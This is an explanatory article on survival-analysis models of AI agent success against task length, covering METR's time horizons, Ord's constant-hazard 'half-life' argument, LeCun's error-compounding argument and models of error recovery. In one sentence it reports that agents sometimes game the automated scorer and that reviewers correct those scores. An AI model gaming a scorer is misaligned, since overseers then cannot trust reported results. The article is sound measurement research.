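# Constant and falling failure hazards in models of AI agent success on long tasks

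## How agent success is measured against task length, and what a hazard is

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Constant-hazard and falling-hazard models describe this decline using survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before they fail. Both treat a task as a length of work that the agent must get through without failing, and the hazard is the risk of failing in the next minute's worth of work. If the hazard is constant throughout the task, success decays exponentially with task length. If it falls as the agent advances, more runs reach the end of very long tasks than under exponential decay.

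In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant hazard as the simplest account of one well-known set of results. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had come to think that the hazard probably falls. Whether the hazard is constant or falling makes little difference for tasks that an agent completes about half the time, but a large difference for month-long tasks and for anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

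### METR's success curve

The results come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of these are single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and called it Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). An update in November 2026 adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows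 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR measures the length of a task by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale (one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count about four attempts for a typical TH1.1 task.

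These times are less reliable than they look. METR leaves out failed attempts, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the ratings downwards, most of all on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people finish. The people timed are also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, so human time means the time of a capable newcomer. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of the task lengths are estimates in the range where constant and falling hazards differ most.

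METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes giving an agent six independent runs at each task, each with a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run. If the score can fall between pass and fail, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and uses it to count the run as one or the other. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scorer and correct those scores.

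For each agent METR then fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. With t for human time, the fitted curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

and it has two parameters. T50 is the 50% horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses one half, and β sets how steeply success drops. The formula is easier to read as odds: S/(1 − S) equals (T50/t)^β. Take an agent with a T50 of 60 minutes and a β of 1. On a 30-minute task its odds are 2 to 1, a success rate of two thirds. On a 60-minute task the odds are even, and on a 120-minute task they are 1 to 2, or one third. Every doubling of the length multiplies the odds by the same factor, which in this case is one half. The fit also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

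T50 has risen quickly from one generation of models to the next, but for any single model it is a rough number. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. (In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had affected such figures, and it has since warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the TH1.1 suite.)

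The curve estimates an average over tasks. Nguyen and Fithian define S(t) as the probability that the agent succeeds in a single run on a task drawn at random from all tasks of human time t in some population. Some of those tasks can be easy for the agent and others hopeless.

METR also reads an 80% horizon, T80, off the same fitted curve, but it adds little independent information. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR explains that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better performance on hard tasks can lower an agent's T80. The data cannot support a 99% horizon, T99. Measuring it would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. Any figure for T99 therefore comes from the shape of the chosen curve, which is one reason the choice of curve matters.

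### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis starts from a function S(t), the probability that something has not failed by time t. For a machine part, t might be hours of use. Ord applies this to agents by letting t be the time a task takes a human and treating the success curve as a survival curve, so completing a two-hour task counts as surviving for two hours.

The hazard is the rate of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far:

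h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

S′(t) is the slope of the curve. It is negative because survival can only drop, so −S′(t) is the rate of failure as a share of all runs that began. Dividing by S(t) gives the rate as a share of the runs still going. If 1,000 runs begin, 500 survive the first hour and 250 survive the second, the hazard is the same in both hours because half of the runs that entered each hour failed, even though the number of failures dropped from 500 to 250. The hazard also determines the curve, since S(t) equals e raised to minus the total hazard accumulated up to t, so smooth success curves and hazards correspond one to one.

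Suppose an agent completes each step of a task with probability 0.99, regardless of what happened earlier, and a single failed step fails the whole task. It completes two steps with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980, ten steps with probability 0.904, and n steps with probability 0.99^n. The success probability reaches one half when 0.99^n = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = 68.97. The agent therefore succeeds 50.5% of the time at 68 steps and 49.98% at 69. Another 69 steps halve the success rate again, to about 25% at 138 steps.

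If the hazard falls instead, so that the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each step up to step 69 and a 1 in 200 chance at each step after that, its success rate at 138 steps is 0.4998 × 0.995^69, or about 35%. This agent and the constant-hazard agent have the same success rate on every task of up to 69 steps, so an experimenter would need longer tasks to tell them apart.

Three families of curve recur in work on agents. The exponential curve is the one with a constant hazard, λ:

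S(t) = exp(−λt), with h(t) = λ

Its T50 is ln 2 / λ, which physicists would call a half-life. The Weibull curve adds a second parameter, the shape κ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), with h(t) = (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1)

The parameter s sets only the time scale, and equals the human time at which success has dropped to about 37%. The sign of the exponent κ − 1 determines how the hazard changes with t. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the exponential again. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises.

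The third is METR's own curve. A logistic function of log time is, as a function of time itself, what statisticians call the log-logistic curve, and its hazard is

h(t) = (β/t) × (t/T50)^β / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that the log-logistic hazard falls throughout when β is at most 1, and first rises and then falls when β is above 1. It is never constant, and far beyond T50 it shrinks roughly as β/t for any β. A log-logistic fit will therefore always show a falling hazard on sufficiently long tasks, even for an agent whose true hazard is constant, so METR's choice of curve is not evidence about whether the hazard is constant or falling. Estimates of κ and β are meaningful only in comparison with other curves.

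The table gives the success rates of three invented agents, each with a T50 of one hour.

| Curve | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 80% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.5 | 71% | 50% | 38% | 25% | 14% |

All three agents have the same 50% horizon, but the two with falling hazards do worse than the exponential agent on short tasks and better on long ones. On eight-hour tasks, the Weibull agent succeeds about 36 times as often as the exponential agent.

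### Steps, human time and wall-clock time

A hazard is a rate of failure per unit of progress, which can be measured in agent steps, wall-clock time or human time. Agent steps are the commands or tool calls the agent makes. Wall-clock time is how long the agent works. Human time is how long the task would take a person, so it does not depend on the agent. METR's curve and the half-lives Ord derives from it both use human time.

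A T50 of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and look fewer things up. METR does not publish the agents' times, which vary a great deal with the company serving the model and the details of the set-up, and Nguyen and Fithian also leave them out of their analysis.

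Confusing steps with human time causes a subtler error, because a hazard can be constant on one scale and fall on the other. As a made-up example, suppose that an agent always has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and that the number of steps grows with the square root of a task's human time, so that a one-hour task takes 50 steps and a four-hour task takes 100. The agent's success rates are then 0.99^50, or 60.5%, and 0.99^100, or 36.6%. A constant hazard per hour of human time would have implied a success rate of 0.605^4, or 13%, on the four-hour task. Measured against human time, the agent's success rate follows a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, which has a falling hazard, even though the hazard per step is constant. An experiment that counts errors per step can therefore find a constant hazard while a curve fitted on human time shows a falling one, and both can be correct.

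Human task times also include overhead. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts, and Kwa and colleagues report that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task may therefore include only a few minutes of work that an agent could fail at.

### A long task as a short one continued

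Ord explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task might struggle with a 16-hour task, even if the longer task is "just one 8-hour task after another". An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This assumes that a two-day task consists of one day's work followed by another day's work of the same kind. Every survival reading of the success curve needs a similar assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. It holds that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the same hazard process run for t minutes. The hazard can change during the task, but the first hour of a two-hour task must carry the same risk as a one-hour task.

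In a medical study this holds automatically, because a patient who reaches the second year has lived through the first. But each point on METR's curve is a different task, and the tasks differ in more than length. In the original suite, a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. An agent doesn't reach the second task by continuing the first. The tasks at the far left of the curve are multiple-choice questions that take seconds, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between those and the HCAST tasks that follow.

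METR's idea of a task partly supports the assumption. METR wants tasks to be coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts, so it treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem. Such work is sequential, so an agent has to get through the early part to reach the late part. But the late part depends on what came before, and it may be harder or easier than a fresh task of the same length.

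METR scores a run by its final result, so the success curve doesn't show where in the task a run went wrong. Kwa and colleagues point out that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, and an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. "Failure" in the survival reading therefore has to mean an error from which the agent never recovers. The timing of that error is an assumption of the model and can't be read from the data.

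Horizon data contain no task at more than one length, so they cannot test the prefix assumption. Zhao proposes testing it by cutting the same task off at several points and running the agent repeatedly on each version. Without such evidence, two hazards need separate names. The hazard of the success curve, described by κ or β, compares short tasks with other, longer tasks. The within-task hazard, with a Weibull shape written k, describes how an agent's risk changes as it advances through one task. They are the same only if the prefix assumption holds and all tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for the agent.

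## The argument for a constant hazard

Ord (2025) treats a long task as a chain of subtasks. Failing any one of them ends the attempt, and a longer task contains more of them. Ord writes the probability of success as Pr(Task) = Pr(Subtask 1 & Subtask 2 & … & Subtask N). If the subtasks all take a person equally long, and the agent is equally likely to fail at each one regardless of what happened before, the probability of success follows the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is the constant hazard.

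The subtasks don't have to be equally hard. Suppose a long project alternates between routine hours, which an agent gets through 95% of the time, and difficult hours, which it gets through 80% of the time. The agent completes two hours of work with probability 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, four hours with probability 58% and six hours with probability 44%. Each additional two hours multiplies the success rate by 0.76, so the success rate falls exponentially with task length, apart from a slight zigzag. The argument holds only if long tasks contain the same mixture of routine and difficult work as short ones.

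### Memorylessness and the half-life

Ord also states the model without relying on a particular list of subtasks. The chance of completing a task depends only on its total human time, however it is divided. For an agent with a T50 of 60 minutes, if a 60-minute task is divided into six 10-minute subtasks, each with a success rate of 89.1%, the chance of completing all six is 0.891^6, or 50%. If the same task is divided into a 20-minute subtask (79.4%) followed by forty 1-minute subtasks (98.9% each, 63.0% for all forty), the product is again 50%.

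In symbols, S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths a and b. It follows that S(2t) is S(t) squared, S(3t) is S(t) cubed, and S(t/2) is the square root of S(t), so the success rate at one length determines the success rate at every other. If the agent succeeds at one-hour tasks with probability S(1), it succeeds at t-hour tasks with probability S(1)^t. The only declining curves that satisfy the condition are therefore exponential, with λ = −ln S(1).

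Dividing both sides by S(a) gives the property that statisticians call memorylessness:

S(a + b) / S(a) = S(b)

The left-hand side is the chance that an agent that has already completed a stretch a will complete another stretch b, and it equals the chance of completing b from a fresh start. After three hours' worth of work without a failure, the agent with a T50 of one hour has a 50% chance of completing the fourth hour, the same as it had for the first. If its success followed a log-logistic curve with the same T50 and a β of 1, that chance would be 80% for the fourth hour.

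Radioactive atoms behave the same way. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on its age, so Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. Any survival curve has a point at which half of the runs have failed, but the same length halves the surviving runs again from every later point only if the hazard is constant. Ord remarks that memorylessness would be surprising in agents that reason. By the third hour of a task, an agent has accumulated code, notes and test results that it lacked at the start, but under this model they do not change how likely it is to fail next.

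### From one success rate to another

Doubling a task's length squares the success probability. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks.

The model also fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The horizon for success rate p is the length at which exp(−λt) = p, so it equals −ln p / λ. Dividing the horizon for p by the horizon for q removes λ:

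T_p / T_q = ln p / ln q

T80 is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times T50 for every agent. As a rough check, the chance of succeeding on three consecutive stretches of length T80 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about one half, so T50 is about three times T80. The table applies the formula to an agent with a T50 of eight hours. Its last column shows how many times T50 must double before that row's horizon reaches the current T50.

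| Success rate | Share of T50 | Horizon if T50 is 8 hours | Doublings behind T50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 (about 1/3) | 2 h 35 min | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 1 h 13 min | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/69) | 7 min | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/690) | 42 s | 9.4 |

Each further nine in the required success rate divides the horizon by about ten. (The first version of Ord's preprint misprints the ratio for 99.9% as 1/70, and Ord's web page has 1/700.) Ord converted these ratios into time lags using the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had estimated. T80 would then reach any given length about one year after T50, T90 about two years after, T99 about four and T99.9 about six. A shorter doubling time shortens these lags in proportion.

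At these ratios, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a working day would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take seven minutes or less. METR's data cannot be used to test the rows for 99% and 99.9%.

### The same model counted in steps

One can also measure length in steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that a model completes each step with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that it never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H, which equals a required success rate s when

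H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5 and p close to 1, the formula simplifies to H ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p), because ln p is almost equal to −(1 − p). The horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so small gains in accuracy lengthen the horizon considerably once accuracy is high. Raising p from 80% to 90% lengthens the 50% horizon from about 3 steps to about 7, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

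The number of steps that a fixed gain in per-step accuracy p adds to the horizon grows with the square of 1 / (1 − p). An extra tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps for a model that is 99% accurate and about 347 steps for one that is 99.8% accurate.

Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that the horizon doubles each time the error rate halves, as when accuracy goes from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to 99.875%. On a benchmark of short questions, these gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points would look like diminishing returns, even though the length of task the model could complete kept doubling. By the same arithmetic, a model that is to complete 100 steps 99% of the time can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

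Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration, and step accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiments. The formula gives a half-life in human time only if the number of steps grows in proportion to human time.

### LeCun's compounding argument

Sinha and colleagues credit their two assumptions to Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University and then also at Meta, who had been using the same algebra against language models since at least 2023. These models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each token they produce as input for the next. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let e be the probability that any given token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

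P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 200-token answer 13% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces earlier versions of this argument to work from 2006 and 2010 on programs that learn by imitating an expert.

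Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. One of his seminar slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

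Independence matters less than this exchange suggests. The probability that n tokens are all correct always equals the product of each token's chance of being correct given that all the earlier ones were. If each of those chances is 0.99, the product is 0.99^n, even if errors cluster after the first one. The argument therefore depends on the rate of first errors staying constant along the output and on a first error being fatal.

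In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the constant rate. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, depend on distant context, and that errors on the remaining tokens become vanishingly rare as context accumulates. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text are key tokens. But if that share is fixed, success would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, the half-life would be about 770 tokens, compared with 69 if every token had a 1% error rate.

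Success avoids exponential decay in this model only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. If it grew as the square root of length, success would follow a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, and a 10,000-token output would contain 100 key tokens and be correct 37% of the time. If 9% of the tokens were key, the same output would be correct about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

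The assumption that errors are fatal is easier to challenge. Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal version counts an answer as correct only if it matches a single right answer token for token, so a wrong token can't be repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses broader measures of quality, such as whether code passes its tests, but still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Models that write out their reasoning can undo earlier errors. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so its probability of being wrong can drop as the text gets longer. Another commenter accepts this for factual errors but argues that long outputs still take a model further and further from the kind of text it was trained on, where it isn't guaranteed to behave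 sensibly.

Software around the model can also repair errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a wrapper that checks each step and backtracks after a wrong one. Miranda proposes modelling such systems as moving between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning. If a system has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 20% chance of getting back at each step once it is off, it has a 95% chance of being on track after 100 steps, and that chance stays the same however long the task becomes. Under LeCun's formula, the chance would be 37% after 100 steps and would approach zero on longer tasks. Miranda sets out how to test which model fits real systems better, but reports no results.

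Ord's hazard is less vulnerable to this objection than LeCun's e, because it counts only failures that cause the whole task to fail. Suppose an agent produces 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. By LeCun's formula, its fatal error rate would be about one in 144,000 tokens. Its overall error rate could be far higher if most of its errors were harmless or the agent repaired them.

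### Ord's evidence

Kwa and colleagues published a figure with one panel for each of six agents. In each panel, bars showed the agent's success rate on tasks grouped by how long they take humans, and a black line showed the fitted log-logistic curve. Ord added a dotted exponential curve to each panel. He judged that the exponential fitted some agents better than the log-logistic curve and others worse, and that it did roughly as well overall. He did not say how he fitted the dotted curves, and he gave no measure of how closely either set of curves matched the bars, so the comparison is only visual.

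Ord then appealed to simplicity. The exponential has one free parameter and the log-logistic has two, and the extra parameter makes it easier to fit noise. If both describe the data equally well, the simpler model is the better guess, and Ord considered it substantially more likely before seeing any data. He argued that any other model implies that the hazard changes systematically during a task, and he thought the data gave no reason to assume that. The appeal to simplicity applies only if the two models fit equally well, and Ord left that statistical question to a formal analysis he had not done.

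Ord made one numerical check, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study. Kwa and colleagues had put its T50 at 59 minutes and its T80 at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of 0.322, which implies a T80 of 19 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and four minutes is a small difference for data of this kind. But METR had read both horizons off its log-logistic curve, so the check compares one assumed curve with another. The gap is also in the direction a falling hazard would produce, since a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a log-logistic β of 1 or a Weibull κ of about 0.8.

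Ord found further support in the growth of the horizons over time. Kwa and colleagues estimated that T50 had been doubling every 212 days and T80 every 213. If the hazard is constant and halves every seven months, all horizons double every seven months. In a paragraph added to the web version, Ord extended this to any survival curve, claiming that lowering the hazard by a factor of k at all times multiplies every horizon by k. This is exactly right only for a constant hazard. For a Weibull curve with κ = 0.5, halving the hazard at all times multiplies every horizon by four. Matching doubling times therefore show that the success curve has kept its shape on a logarithmic scale as agents improved. They are compatible with a constant hazard and with any other shape that stays the same from one generation to the next.

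### What Ord inferred and what he left open

Ord tentatively took the apparent fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, that an agent has to succeed at every one, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The conclusion about recovery is weaker than the others. One agent might make an error at 1 step in 100 and never repair any. Another might make an error at 10 steps in 100 and promptly repair nine out of ten. Both have a 1% chance per step of an error that makes the task fail, so they have the same exponential success curve. If the rate of new errors stayed the same throughout a task, a constant hazard would rule out recovery that gets steadily better or worse. But it can't show how often agents recover, because the success curve records only how runs end.

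Ord claimed only that the hazard seemed roughly constant, and he called his results "merely suggestive". He asked for a formal statistical comparison of the exponential with METR's log-logistic curve, and for tests on other suites of tasks. He also wanted to know whether people's success declines differently from agents', as METR's human data seemed to indicate. He warned in a footnote that averaging over easier and harder tasks could hide a constant hazard within each task. Gus Hamilton's analysis of the fits later persuaded him that the hazard probably falls.

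Ord suggested from the start that the constant-hazard model could also serve as a baseline. If an agent's success rate departs systematically from exponential decay, the direction of the departure may hint at what the agent is doing wrong, or right, as a task goes on.

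## What would make the hazard fall or rise during a task

The hazard changes during a task if the work becomes riskier or safer, or if the agent becomes worse or better at it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the path-level hazard from the marginal hazard. The path-level hazard is the risk that a particular run will fail at its next step, given what has happened in it so far. The marginal hazard averages that risk over all runs that have not yet failed, and it determines the success curve.

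The marginal hazard can change even if the agent behaves the same way throughout. Suppose a run has a 5% risk of failing at each step if its notes contain a wrong assumption, and no risk otherwise. If the share of surviving runs with a wrong assumption grows, the marginal hazard rises, although neither risk has changed.

### Why the hazard might fall

One reason the hazard might fall during a task is that the hardest decisions often come first. An agent has to understand the request and choose an approach at the start, and a mistake there can spoil all the work that follows. Wang and colleagues describe a failed run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. Within about the first 20 of its 98 actions, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It spent its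 remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Risk concentrated at the start of a task doesn't always make success depart from an exponential decline with task length. If every task, whatever its length, opened with one decision that the agent got wrong 20% of the time, success would drop steeply over very short task lengths and slowly after that, and a Weibull fit would give a κ below 1. But the opening decisions of a month-long project are probably harder than those of a ten-minute script. Suppose that a task's total risk is proportional to its length, and that half of this risk always comes in the first tenth of the task. The hazard is then nine times as high in the first tenth as in the rest, yet success declines exactly exponentially with task length, so κ equals 1. The prefix assumption fails here, because the first hour of a ten-hour task carries five times as much risk as a whole one-hour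 task.

The agent may also learn where the files are, which commands work and what the tests check as it works, making its later steps less likely to fail. This knowledge is in the agent's context and notes, and a replacement agent would have to acquire it again. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is therefore worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts at the high initial hazard. For an agent with a T50 of one hour and a hazard that follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5, the success rate on a four-hour task is 25%. If four fresh agents each worked on one hour of the task, all four would succeed only 6% of the time.

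The post infers a falling hazard from curves fitted across tasks, which is not enough to show that replacing the agent partway through a task would make failure more likely. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the fitted hazard fall without any change in the agent's behaviour, and replacing the agent would then have no effect on the risk of failure. Replacement would also add little risk if the later hours were safer because the plan was already settled and the new agent inherited it.

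Finally, checking and repair may improve during the task. As a program grows, the agent can write more tests, and these can expose new errors sooner. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an external check. Repair also depends on the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools, memory and retries. For the hazard to fall, these checks have to become more useful as the task goes on, whereas a good test suite available from the first step makes repair good throughout. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, but this was an improvement between models, not during a run.

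### Why the hazard might rise

Errors can stay in the context or in files, where later steps build on them. Sinha and colleagues also found experimentally that models make more errors when their context already contains their own errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of adding a permanent error, and each error raises the risk of failure at every later step by 0.1 percentage points. The marginal hazard is then about 0.29% after 100 steps and 0.54% after 200, so it almost doubles when the length doubles, as on a Weibull curve with a shape close to 2.

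The agent also has more to keep track of as the task goes on, even in a run without errors. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to survive in a simulated world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but could lose details they had read early on when no error message reminded them.

The hazard may also rise during a task if later steps depend on more of the earlier ones. Suppose an agent builds a system in which any two components have a 0.1% chance of being fatally incompatible. Twenty components form 190 pairs, so the system works with probability 0.999^190, or 83%. Forty components form 780 pairs, and the probability drops to 46%. If the hazard per component were constant, the probability for forty components would be about 68%. The twentieth component can conflict with 19 earlier ones and the fortieth with 39, so the hazard per component grows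 in proportion to the number already built.

### A two-state model of recovery

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a small model that combines errors with repair. A run that has not failed is either clean or contaminated, where contaminated means that it contains an uncorrected error. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

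Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 as illustrations, not estimates. With these values, raising the recovery rate r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate.

The model also shows how the hazard changes from step to step. Only contaminated runs can fail, so the marginal hazard is b multiplied by the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. Every run starts clean, which makes the hazard zero at the first step. After that step 3% of runs are contaminated, and the hazard at the second step is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%. The contaminated share keeps growing until it reaches a level at which it no longer changes, and the hazard then stays at

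h = [(q + r + b) − √((q + r + b)² − 4qb)] / 2

When r is much larger than q and b, this is close to qb / (q + r + b).

| Step | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.52% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.55% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.26% |
| Long run | 3.0% | 0.55% | 0.26% |

In the three cases, 11%, 59% and 77% of runs survive 100 steps, and half the runs have failed after about 44, 130 and 268 steps.

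These recovery rates may be too high. With r at 0.2 and b at 0.05, agents eventually repair 80% of their errors, but *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small open model repaired only 19%. A single fixed rate is also too simple. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a median recovery time of two steps, but some recoveries took 48 steps on web tasks and 78 on desktop tasks. If agents repaired half of their errors within two steps and kept the same recovery rate afterwards, only about one error in 17 million would last longer than 48 steps. Some errors must therefore be much harder to notice or repair than others. If the harder errors are also eventually fatal, they accumulate in the surviving runs, and the hazard rises for longer before it levels off.

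### A lower hazard and a falling one

Recovery lowers the hazard in the table from the third step onwards, but in every column the hazard still rises during the task and then levels off. With r at 0.2, 59% of runs survive 100 steps and 34% survive 200, which is close to 0.59². An agent that repairs most of its errors at a steady rate has a longer half-life than one that repairs none, but its long-run success still decays exponentially.

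This distinction affects an explanation Ord offered for METR's human data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's preprint gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better than agents at correcting failed subtasks. If they were better by a fixed amount, they would have a longer half-life, but their success would still decline exponentially. For it to decline as slowly as it did, they would have to get better at correcting failures as the task went on. Ord also noted that averaging over people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

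Ord later observed that newer models had a lower hazard at all times during a task, but the shape of the hazard had barely changed. A higher r or a lower q in newer models would have roughly that effect.

In the two-state model, the hazard falls if enough runs begin contaminated. Suppose half of all runs begin that way because the agent has misread the task, and r is 0.2. The hazard is 2.5% at the first step, 1.1% at the fifth and 0.67% at the tenth, and then approaches 0.55%. It falls because most of the runs that began with a misreading fail or recover during these early steps.

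The hazard also falls if r increases during the task, but r cannot exceed 0.95 because r + b cannot exceed 1. When r is 0.95, the long-run hazard is 0.15%. On a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5, the hazard halves each time the agent has gone four times as far. An agent whose r started at 0.2 could follow that curve only until it had gone about 14 times as far. After that, its hazard could keep falling only if it made fewer new errors or if a smaller share of its errors became fatal.

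If an evaluator scores only the final result, a curve fitted to short tasks can show a falling hazard even though q, r and b are fixed. A run that is still contaminated when it ends has not failed for good in the model, but it would probably not pass METR's checks. If success means ending clean, the success curve for r = 0.2 has an apparent hazard of 3% at the first step, 1.3% at the fifth, 0.70% at the tenth and 0.55% by the twentieth. The apparent hazard starts high because the agent has no time to repair a mistake on a very short task. As tasks get longer, the share of surviving runs that end contaminated levels off at about one in nine. Miranda's model of agents going on and off track is the extreme case in which b is zero, so the apparent hazard falls to zero.

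### Models with more states

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use the same kind of mathematics to describe recorded runs in more detail. Their software groups steps into kinds, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying. It counts how often each kind follows another, and estimates the chance of moving from each kind to either of two final states, success and failure. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and the process stops when it reaches a final state.

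R(d), computed from this chain, is the probability that a run has succeeded by step d. It rises with d because the set of tasks is fixed and the agent gets more steps to complete them. METR's curve declines because it runs from short tasks to longer ones. In Wang and colleagues' model, which has no success state, a run has to survive a given number of steps.

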